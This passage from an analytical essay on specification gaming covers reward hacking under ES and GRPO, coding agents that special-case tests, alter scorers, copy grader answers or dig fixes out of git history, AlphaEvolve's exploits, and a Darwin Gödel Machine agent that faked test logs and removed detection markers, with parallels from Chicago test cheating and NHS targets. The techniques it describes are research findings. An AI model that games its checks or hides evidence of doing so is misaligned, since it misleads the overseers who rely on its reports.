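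Much of the movement probably comes from the noise. Even if the scores carried no information, an ES step with learning rate $\alpha$ and $N$ copies would move a typical parameter by about $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$. With Qiu and colleagues' Countdown settings, $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $N = 30$, that is about 0.00009. Random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so 500 steps would move the parameter by about 0.002, twice the noise ES uses to explore. Qiu and colleagues found that the parameter changes on Countdown looked much like a random walk.

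Forgetting isn't specification gaming, because it doesn't raise the score. But a developer who chose ES to avoid nonsense answers could still get a model that is worse at other tasks, and the conciseness reward would not reveal it. Abdi and colleagues didn't repeat the conciseness task, and they measured forgetting with one benchmark on a smaller model, so the same loss may not have occurred in the conciseness experiment.

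Their results also weaken the claim that ES is the better optimizer. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. On Countdown with the Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4% and ES 53.0%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 31.0% for GRPO and 37.3% for ES with a model of the same family and size. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the reversal. Any of these differences could also affect how often GRPO hacks a reward.

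### One task and one exploit

The conciseness result needs an independent replication, preferably with many more runs and several kinds of exploit. *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab, which ran the original experiment, describes follow-up work on harder reasoning tasks, calibrated confidence, compressed models and the theory of ES, but no repeat of the reward-hacking comparison. In slides for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues still list a lower tendency to hack rewards among the advantages of ES, but give no new data on hacking. Liu and colleagues also compared an evolutionary search to GRPO without a drift penalty, but their search rewrote text and left the model's parameters unchanged, so it does not replicate the conciseness result.

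One exploit on one task isn't enough evidence that ES games less in general. But the same model and the same flawed reward sometimes led to different behaviour under different optimizers, which counts against the strongest form of the one-phenomenon reading. The type of optimizer wasn't the only factor. GRPO with a slightly stronger drift penalty also avoided the nonsense, and among the runs with little or no penalty, the random seed alone could determine whether the model gave short answers or meaningless ones.

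## Language-model coding agents and their tests

In the conciseness experiment, one stray symbol could earn the full reward. A language-model coding agent usually needs several steps to game its tests, such as finding a file, opening it and copying its contents, so its reasoning during the task matters more.

A coding agent's score comes from tests, as GenProg's did. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers build the agent's tasks from public software projects. They pick a bug that people have already fixed and reset the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets this old version and a description of the bug. When it finishes, a program runs hidden tests that the old version fails and the human fix passes. If the agent's code passes them, the agent earns the reward in training or the point on a benchmark.

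### Passing without solving the task

An agent can write code that works only for the cases in the tests, which programmers call special-casing. Suppose it has to write a function that recognises leap years, and it knows the four tests: 2000 and 2024 are leap years, 1900 and 2023 are not. The intended solution checks whether the year divides by 4 and handles the exceptions for centuries. But this single line also passes:

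`return year in (2000, 2024)`

The function gives the wrong answer for 2028 and all other leap years. But one extra test on a random year would catch the error only about a quarter of the time, because most years aren't leap years and the function correctly rejects those.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found more elaborate versions in real patches. One patch skipped exactly the item the test examined. Another detected the random numbers the tests generated and looked up the answers in a table.

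An agent can also alter the scorer instead of solving the problem, because many test programs run the agent's code and load its files. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied three ways to do this: making the test program stop early and report success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a settings file that turns failures into passes.

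An agent can also look up the answer instead of working it out. Git, the program that stores most projects' histories, doesn't immediately delete later versions when someone resets a project to an earlier one, so the human fix may still be there unless the developers clean the history. The US standards institute NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks, found agents looking up the fix.

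*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a similar case outside bug fixing. OpenAI's model o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight commands. Instead, it used two commands to find an index that belonged to the grader and copy the answers from it.

Thaman's most common category, faking work that a later step depends on, accounts for 31% of the exploits and doesn't fit neatly under any of these. For example, a DeepSeek model that was supposed to train a classifier read the checking program and saw that it never loaded the classifier. The model then submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

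Reports of such behaviour became common in 2025. Gui writes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models find leaked solutions and copy the grader's answers. Later that year, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by gaming them. According to NIST, some leading models gamed the tests in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

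### Training on leaky tasks

A trained model could game its tests because of rewards it received in training, its reasoning about the task in front of it, or descriptions or examples of exploits it has seen. These causes can also act together.

The best-known evidence about training is Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text. Developers then tuned V3 mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had one of 13.9%. The gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in each of four task families.

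Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two tuning processes also differed in other ways. The same pattern appears in models from other companies. For example, GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while o3, a reasoning model, had a rate of 11.8%. But these models also differ in capability and training data.

None of this shows that the training tasks had tests that accept wrong patches. Rajan measured that more directly by asking a language model to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the human fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the attacker. The differences don't all matter equally, and only 4 of Sonnet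 4's 11 tasks showed one on an input that the bug report mentioned.

Rajan also checked successful attempts that developers had used to train an open coding agent. A reviewing model judged that 6.9% of the 873 patches that differed from the reference fix were wrong even though the tests had accepted them, compared with 5.4% in a second training set. No person labelled the cases, and Rajan makes no claim about how the wrong fixes affected the trained agents.

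Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an explanation from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model special-cases tests at least partly because doing so earned reward during its training.

### Reasoning during the task

Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of Thaman's exploit episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit, usually about saving time or getting a valid submission in. The DeepSeek model with the empty file, for example, cited time constraints.

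Some agents take a shortcut after recognising that it is illegitimate. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. A log file contained the location of a successful design that a colleague had saved. After a checker rejected seven of the model's designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next command.

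Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, had a language model look for signs of such awareness in runs that two other models had judged to be gaming. Six of the seven agents each named the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of their gaming runs. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no sign of awareness in nearly half of its own.

A model's stated reason isn't necessarily the cause of its behavior, since it can write a justification for something it was going to do anyway. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested two Claude models with reasoning switched off. Both exploited tasks at least as often as with reasoning on, so they evidently didn't need to write out a plan first.

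Agents' response to harder tasks is some indirect evidence that they take into account how much work an honest solution requires. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that kept the same exploits available but raised the median length of the honest solution from 12 commands to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest solutions become too complex.

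Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities, however. If R1-Zero had the same chance of gaming at every command, going from 12 commands to 23 would by itself raise its rate to

$$1-(1-0.139)^{23/12}\approx 25\%,$$

slightly more than Thaman observed. The same calculation takes o3 from 11.8% to about 21%, against an observed 19.6%. It doesn't explain GPT-4o, which rose from 0.9% to 4.1% when the extra commands predict only 1.7%. So for the models that game most, the harder tasks may show little more than longer exposure to the same temptation.

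### Learning an exploit from a description or a colleague

Unlike GenProg, a language model can learn about an exploit by reading about it. Hu and colleagues trained four small open models on programming problems, using a scorer that was vulnerable to three tricks. They told some models about the tricks in the prompt, and first trained others on synthetic documents about how the testing software works. A stricter scorer, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the programs worked.

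All four models learned to game the scorer under both conditions. When the prompt included the tricks, the pass rate on the vulnerable scorer rose while the pass rate on the strict scorer stayed near zero. Some of those prompts also included an instruction not to use the tricks, which delayed the gaming and made it less frequent but didn't prevent it.

Hu and colleagues then used two of the trained models as teammates for other models that had not been through this training. Each of these other models saw programs its teammate had written for other tasks, then wrote its own. After seeing ten programs from the teammate that favoured the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 used one of the tricks in 85% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Most of the smaller open models also stayed near zero, possibly because they couldn't work out how to copy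 the trick.

How often Opus 4.7 copied an exploit depended on the exploit's form. The other teammate usually stopped the tests early with an exit command, and Opus 4.7 copied from it in only 19% of programs. Hu and colleagues think this is because the settings file looks like useful test equipment, while an unexplained exit command looks out of place.

Teammates seem to spread the tricks most when they have both read the documents and had reinforcement learning. Teammates with only one of the two barely spread them.

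An exploit can also outlast the agent that introduced it. In a chain, each agent sees $k$ passing programs from the agent before it. Let $x$ be the share of those programs that are hacks, $\theta_1$ the chance that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and $u_0$ the chance that it passes the tests after seeing none. When $x$ is small, the agent sees one hack with probability of about $kx$, so the next share is roughly

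$$x' \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

The hack spreads if $k\theta_1$ is greater than $u_0$. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the hack's share shrinks by almost half at each step if agents solve 90% of the tasks honestly, but grows by two-thirds if they solve only 30%. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that honest programs generally diluted the hacks across the full set of tasks, but hacks persisted in several chains on hard tasks. This is a form of selection, since agents hand on whatever passes the tests.

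### Exploit rates from 0% to 100%

Prasad and colleagues built the opportunity for gaming into the data. In one of their three tasks, an agent predicts a number for each row of a table, and rows from the same user share a hidden offset. The public test set contains users from the training data, so the agent can raise its score by looking up each user's average. The lookup is useless on a held-out set of new users. It would be a sensible method if every future row came from a known user, but half of the runs included a rule that warned against it.

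*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) took 89 existing computer tasks and added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. File-monitoring software recorded whether the agent opened them, so nobody had to judge the agent's motives.

CheatBench covers ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing, board games and software engineering. Most tasks contain a planted clue that leads to forbidden help. An agent that notices the clue counts as cheating only if it then follows it, for example by reading another candidate's answer.

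| Study | Source of temptation | What counts as gaming | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Ordinary weaknesses in how the tasks are set up and graded | Any of six kinds of exploit in the logs | 0% to 13.9% by model |
| Prasad and colleagues | A statistical shortcut in the data | A final solution that relies on the shortcut, as judged by two models | 57.1% overall; 20.8% to 76.1% by model |
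| Roth and colleagues | A folder with the solution and tests | Opening or changing those files | 22.7% to 47.7% by model, without a warning |
| Phan and colleagues | Usually a planted clue to forbidden help | An attempt to use the help | 11% to 78% by model |

These rates come from different models, but they differ mainly because the benchmarks differ. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models they had tested on two older coding benchmarks. The models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. The ranking of the models changed too, with GLM-5.2 having the highest rate of the four with the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

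### Why the rates differ

An agent can exploit only what it can access. Thaman did not deliberately add weaknesses, while Roth and colleagues left the solution in a folder that an agent would probably see when it first looked around. In the runs Roth and colleagues examined, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of the run. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Repairing the specification therefore reduced exploits across many different models, as the one-phenomenon reading predicts.

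Repairing the tests is hard to automate, however. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix.

Difficulty also matters in Prasad and colleagues' experiment. The average exploit rate fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 48% with 100,000, perhaps because the intended pattern is easier to find in more data. The rate didn't fall on the task with the shared users, where looking up the answer stayed easy.

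Instructions have a large but unreliable effect. Roth and colleagues compared the original prompts with versions that added a general warning about vulnerabilities or a direct order not to read the folder.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
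| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic of these, because developers who knew about a particular flaw could remove it. In one run, GLM-5.2 gamed even the direct order. It had already run the solution script, and it reasoned that the order prohibited reading the files but not running them.

Prasad and colleagues' rule against shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be effective. Phan and colleagues found that such reminders could reduce cheating substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with one of them. They left explicit bans out of their main tests because tests with a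 ban would mostly measure whether a model follows instructions.

The result of an earlier chess experiment depends on what a reasonable agent would infer from the wording of its task. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the agent had to show its ability against other players instead of beating the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply. An agent that has to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think it is allowed to use one.

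The planted folder raises the same problem. Its note says that the files are for checking the benchmark, but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the task without them. Roth and colleagues' software counts this as gaming, just as it does when an agent copies the solution and says nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead counts a model as cheating in its own evaluations if the model goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule.

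Researchers also differ in the unit they count. In its software engineering category, CheatBench counts a task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. With five independent attempts per task, an agent that cheats in 20% of attempts would have a rate of 67%. The reported rates in this category range from 0% to 68% and are a poor guide to rates in the other categories. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 0% in software engineering and 72% overall.

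Several of the counts are also lower bounds, because Roth and colleagues detect only the exploits they planted and AISI's automated monitor can miss exploits. An exploit rate therefore depends on the model, the tasks and the detection method. It doesn't measure how often agents game ordinary programming work, where nobody has planted a solution and the user may not object to the agent looking one up.

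### A learned shortcut or a result of reasoning training

Gui removed the answer and tested whether agents still searched for it. He gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. He blocked the network and removed every later version from each project's history. Nearly every model searched at least once. Some tried to download the fix, some looked through Git's internal storage for deleted versions, and some searched the whole disk.

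He doesn't count everything that looks suspicious. An agent that lists the project's full history with a routine command is doing ordinary engineering, and one that remembers the fix from its training text is using knowledge it already has. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered a fix but then tried to download it, which he counts. When the download failed, it worked out the fix from the code.

Gui argues that the models learned this searching as a shortcut. In his account, they trained on tasks whose histories contained the answer, earned reward by searching, and kept searching when there was nothing left to find. He points out that different models use similar sequences of commands. Claude Opus 4.8, which he ran as a baseline, did nothing he considers gaming, so a capable coding model doesn't have to behave this way.

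But Gui infers the leaky training from the models' behaviour. The models might use similar commands only because Git offers few ways to look for deleted versions. A failed search isn't necessarily a habit either, because the agent doesn't know in advance that the history is clean. One DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project and reset it, so the fix might still be present. It could have worked that out from general knowledge of how people build benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation went much further and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues list reward gaming as a contributing factor in the incident.

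Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues attribute gaming to reasoning training in general. They found gaming in five settings that involve no programming. For example, a customer-service agent could withhold the rating link from rude customers, and a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. A model can't have learned to withhold a rating link by searching a project's history. Reasoning training raised the exploit rate in these settings by an average of 43% across four pairs of models, though the shared training was on maths and coding problems.

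In the coding settings, however, the average rise was 301%. That fits Gui's account better, since the models gamed most in the kind of task they were trained on. Both explanations could be true, since a model rewarded for exploiting leaky programming tasks might learn the particular commands as well as a broader tendency to do whatever scores well.

Researchers could test these two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, leaving the answers in the history for one copy and removing them for the other. If Gui is right, only the first copy should later search for answers in a clean project. If reasoning training is enough to cause the searching, both copies should do it, and removing the answers from the training tasks would not solve the problem.

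## Evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variants

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs and selects among them, much as GenProg did, but uses a language model to write the new variants. Comparing the two systems' exploits can help show which features of specification gaming come from the model's informed proposals and which come from selection.

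Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Many of them ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of a shape. The search works like this:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns a score.
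2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs and shows them to the language model, along with the description and any advice from the user.
3. The language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator scores them.
5. The high scorers become the basis for later variants, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for days.

The candidates are often search programs themselves. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects using little compute.

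AlphaEvolve does no training on the target problem, so its language model doesn't change (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026). A successful exploit therefore survives only in the population of programs, whereas in reinforcement learning it would alter the model's parameters. The exploit influences later proposals when AlphaEvolve shows the model a program that contains it.

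### A list with a false length

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, but the evaluator has to handle whatever a candidate returns. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it.

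Python, the language of these programs, lets a program define its own type of list, with its own rule for calculating length. Suppose an evaluator scores an arrangement of spheres by the length of the list that contains them. An ordinary list of 12 spheres has a length of 12, but a program could put the same spheres in its own type of list and make the length a million. Bäuerle and colleagues don't describe the task or the repair, but an evaluator that accepted only ordinary lists would block this version of the exploit. Hu and colleagues studied a similar trick in coding agents, an object that counts as equal to anything.

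GenProg could hardly have found this exploit, because it never writes new code. A language model trained on plenty of Python can write the new type in one step. But a GenProg candidate that broke PHP badly enough to crash the test script also corrupted its own measurement without editing the scorer.

### Two impossible scores

Other exploits required less knowledge of programming. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried asks for a function $f$ that overlaps well with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. The score was

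$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2},$$

which mathematicians had proved can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimates and scored impossibly high.

An estimate can go wrong when a program samples a function at fixed points. The program misses a narrow spike that falls between two points, and counts the spike as much too wide if a sample lands on it. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded functions made of flat steps of fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems.

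They did repair the second exploit. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and three points all joined to one another form a triangle. The problem is to find how small the share of possible triangles can be in a large graph with a given share of the possible edges. Mathematicians already knew the exact answer, so this was a test of AlphaEvolve. Each candidate returned 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, connected the points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines.

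The true curve is made of upward-bulging arches, so a straight line between two corners runs below it. For example, a large graph can have half of the possible edges and no triangles, or two-thirds of the edges and 22.2% of the triangles. Halfway between, at 58.3% of the edges, the line is at 11.1% of the triangles, but the known formula gives a minimum of 11.9%. AlphaEvolve chose valid graphs whose connecting lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, and the resulting area was smaller than the true minimum.

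Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by using two facts about the true curve. It never falls as the share of edges grows, and its slope never exceeds 3. From each point, the evaluator now drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. The true curve never rises above these lines, so no choice of graphs could score better than the true curve. The search then converged to the correct answer.

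AlphaEvolve's instructions for this problem specified 100 lists of numbers and didn't mention graphs, so the language model had little information to indicate that the straight lines misrepresented anything. Selection for a smaller area is enough to explain the exploit, just as selection for height explains Krčah's motionless towers.

### What an exact check costs

Georgiev and colleagues could tell that both scores were impossible because somebody had already proved a limit. On an open problem, a slightly inflated score would look like a new record, so they needed evaluators they could trust.

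Researchers using AlphaEvolve sometimes blocked an exploit in advance. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, they required the contacts to lie inside a bounded cube, because the search could otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. In other problems, they had to choose between a fast evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used exact fractions. But a good check can make a numerical result trustworthy. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and the remaining error was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

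Exact scoring doesn't help if the evaluator tests the wrong cases. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an $n \times n$ grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The researchers prompted the language model for a method that worked for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only values of $n$ that were perfect squares. One evolved program was optimal for those values and inconsistent for others. Smith and colleagues found the same overfitting in program repair, and asking the language model for a general method did not prevent it here.

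A design can also score well by luck. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The score combined false alarms and missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues mention unintentional reward hacking as a problem. But one job tried about 2,500 designs, and even if all were equally good, with normally distributed errors in their scores, the best would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Testing on separate data guards against this, and an evolved design still outperformed the existing ones on their test set.

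### Sakana AI's two systems

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had similar trouble with two systems announced in 2025. The AI CUDA Engineer evolved code for graphics chips, and its specification rewarded fast code that gave the right output. Outside readers found that some of the reported speedups were false. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company said it had since made the evaluation more robust.

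The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. According to Sakana, an agent sometimes faked a log showing that it had run tests and passed them. The researchers then tried rewarding agents for not making up such results, which they detected using special markers in the output. One agent removed the markers, so the detector indicated success although the problem remained. Like the GenProg variant that deleted the answer files, this agent destroyed the evidence used for scoring.

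### More frequent or only more elaborate?

None of these studies reports an exploit rate. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, and one of their participants said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". The researchers logged every experiment and its candidates, so they could probably count the exploits. Georgiev and colleagues come closest, reporting that the function search always ended in cheating, but that was one problem, set up before they had much experience with the system.

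A language model can write exploits that GenProg couldn't, such as the new type of list. It is harder to say whether using one also makes exploits more frequent. A model that usually writes sensible code should rarely produce accidents such as a program that sleeps forever, but it can write an exploit that needs several coordinated lines, which blind mutation would almost never produce.

GenProg and AlphaEvolve also differ in how they score variants. GenProg's tests usually gave no credit for partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores sometimes guided AlphaEvolve better, and one of Bäuerle's participants asked for partial scores for the same reason. Such scoring is a form of reward shaping and has the same risk. If a slightly better exploit earns a slightly better score, as in the triangle problem, selection can improve the exploit step by step. So even if AlphaEvolve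 did game its scores more often than GenProg, the language model might not be the cause.

Researchers could isolate the language model's effect by keeping the evaluator fixed and counting exploits under blind mutation, a weak model and a strong one. Georgiev and colleagues did part of this by running one problem 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but they don't compare how often the two models' programs gamed the score.

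### Catching exploits before and during a search

A full AlphaEvolve run can take days and thousands of calls to the language model, so its developers tried to catch flaws in the specification before each run. They gave a language model, called the critique agent, a list of patterns that had led to reward hacking during development. The agent checks a new experiment for these patterns and warns the user if it finds any. The user can also run a short test and look at pictures of the results.

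Bäuerle and colleagues say that the critique agent identified common hacks effectively and that participants found its warnings helpful. But exploits still commonly emerged once the search was under way, and Bäuerle and colleagues concede that there is limited evidence that tools like this work. An agent that works from a list of past exploits is also likely to be weakest against new ones.

Participants found the remaining exploits much as Krčah did, by looking at the search's output. The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so participants mostly relied on pictures, the constructed objects and the progress of the scores. They often launched a short exploratory run, changed the specification and started again.

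*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that checks candidates during the search. After a program passes evaluation, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper bars flagged programs from becoming parents, because a single hack with an inflated score could otherwise take over the population.

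Suppose each parent has five offspring, every offspring of a hack inherits the exploit, and hacks always outscore honest programs. Without review, one hack becomes 5 in the next generation and 25 in the one after. If the reviewing agent catches each hack independently with probability $d$, a hack has an average of $5(1-d)$ undetected offspring. To stop the spread, the agent has to keep that average at or below one, which means catching at least 80% of hacks.

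In practice, the agent's verdicts won't be independent. Variants descended from an exploit resemble it, so an agent that missed the original will probably miss them too. The search could then keep the exploits that the agent fails to recognise, just as Ofria's test spared organisms that replicated quickly but looked slow when tested.

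## Targets and cheating in human institutions

Teachers, hospital managers and factory directors also work to measures that other people set, and they were gaming those measures long before Sims's experiments with simulated creatures. If this is the same phenomenon as specification gaming, it can't depend on anything specific to computers.

Social scientists often describe the gaming of targets with one of two laws. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the first in the 1970s while writing about monetary policy. It states that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood, 2006). The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The American psychologist Donald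 Campbell formulated the second law, also in the 1970s. It states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures", and the more it tends to distort the process it was meant to monitor.

Under Goodhart's law, a statistic stops being informative when it is used as a target. Under Campbell's law, the work being measured can also get worse. A teacher who changes her students' test answers makes the scores unreliable, while one who stops teaching whatever isn't on the test changes what the students learn.

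### Changed answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary-school classrooms each year. The tests were multiple-choice, and school staff tidied the answer sheets before handing them in, so they could easily change answers.

Jacob and Levitt had every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, and they looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year, followed by unusually small gains for the same students the next. A good teacher can also produce a jump, but her students should keep more of it.

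The second sign was a suspicious pattern in the answers. In one class, more than half the students gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test, where the questions were hard. Other suspicious patterns included unusually similar answers across a whole class and students who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can appear by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted the classes that showed both and subtracted the number they would expect if nobody cheated. In its simplest form, the estimate is

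$$N_{\text{cheat}} = N_{\text{both}} - N \times S \times A,$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $S$ is the share of honest classes with suspicious score changes, and $A$ is the share of honest classes with suspicious answers. They estimated $S$ and $A$ from classes that looked fairly ordinary on the other sign. With cut-offs that mark 5% of classes on each sign, about 2.5 classes in 1,000 would show both by chance if the signs were independent. In Chicago, about 11 in 1,000 did. That is the figure for a single test, and students took four a year.

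Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering students' answers to simulate cheating. When they corrected six answers for half of the students in a class, the method caught more than half of the classes if the changes were in one block, but only a little over a third if they were scattered. The true rate of cheating is therefore probably higher than their estimate. When they shuffled students into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating.

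The school system later provided a better check by retesting more than 100 classes in spring 2002. Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that scores fell sharply in the classes their method had flagged, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains. The retest served much the same purpose as the held-out tests that Smith and colleagues used on repaired programs.

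Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and it soon required third- and sixth-graders to reach minimum scores before moving up a grade. Jacob and Levitt estimate that in a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the cheating rate on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. The overall rate was only 1.1%, so these are large increases. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

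Classes that combined two grades were also 65% less likely to show signs of cheating, probably because changing the answers took more effort when there were two different tests to work with.

So cheating rose where honest success was least likely, much as Thaman's models gamed more on harder tasks. But most classrooms showed no sign of cheating even after the stakes increased. Jacob and Levitt calculate that the extra cheating could have inflated the city's average reading level by only about 0.01 of a school year.

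### Waiting times in England

Managers in the English health service gamed their targets in many more ways than were seen in Chicago, where the gaming was mostly one kind of act. From 2001, the government published an annual star rating for each NHS trust, the type of organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most, and managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming or dismissal.

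Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. According to official figures, almost nobody in England in March 2003 had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

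Bevan and Hood then collected the evidence of gaming from inspections, audits and a parliamentary inquiry.

| Target | What some organisations did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Recorded slower responses as faster than 8 minutes | Signs of altered times in a third of ambulance trusts |
| Deal with emergency patients within 4 hours | Kept patients in ambulances outside until the hospital was sure of meeting the target | Inspectors' findings |
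| Find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | Inspectors' report on one trust |
| Limit waits for first appointments and planned admissions | Altered waiting lists improperly | Nine trusts and nearly 6,000 patient records |
| See new eye patients promptly | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target | At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years at one hospital |

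The clearest statistical evidence is in the ambulance response times. The number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer. In some trusts, it spiked at 8 minutes and then dropped suddenly, as if staff had recorded calls that took between 8 and 9 minutes as taking 8 minutes or less. Trusts could also choose which calls to count. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, far too wide a range to reflect only differences between their patients.

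Altering a recorded response time corrupts the record without changing the service, so it resembles the GenProg variant that deleted its answer files. Cancelling follow-up appointments did change the service and severely harmed patients, but the figures for new patients were presumably accurate.

It is much harder to say how common any of this was. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined, but nobody systematically audited the performance figures. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious reader could see the lack of audits as deliberate, since a government that wants to report success has little reason to look for evidence against it.

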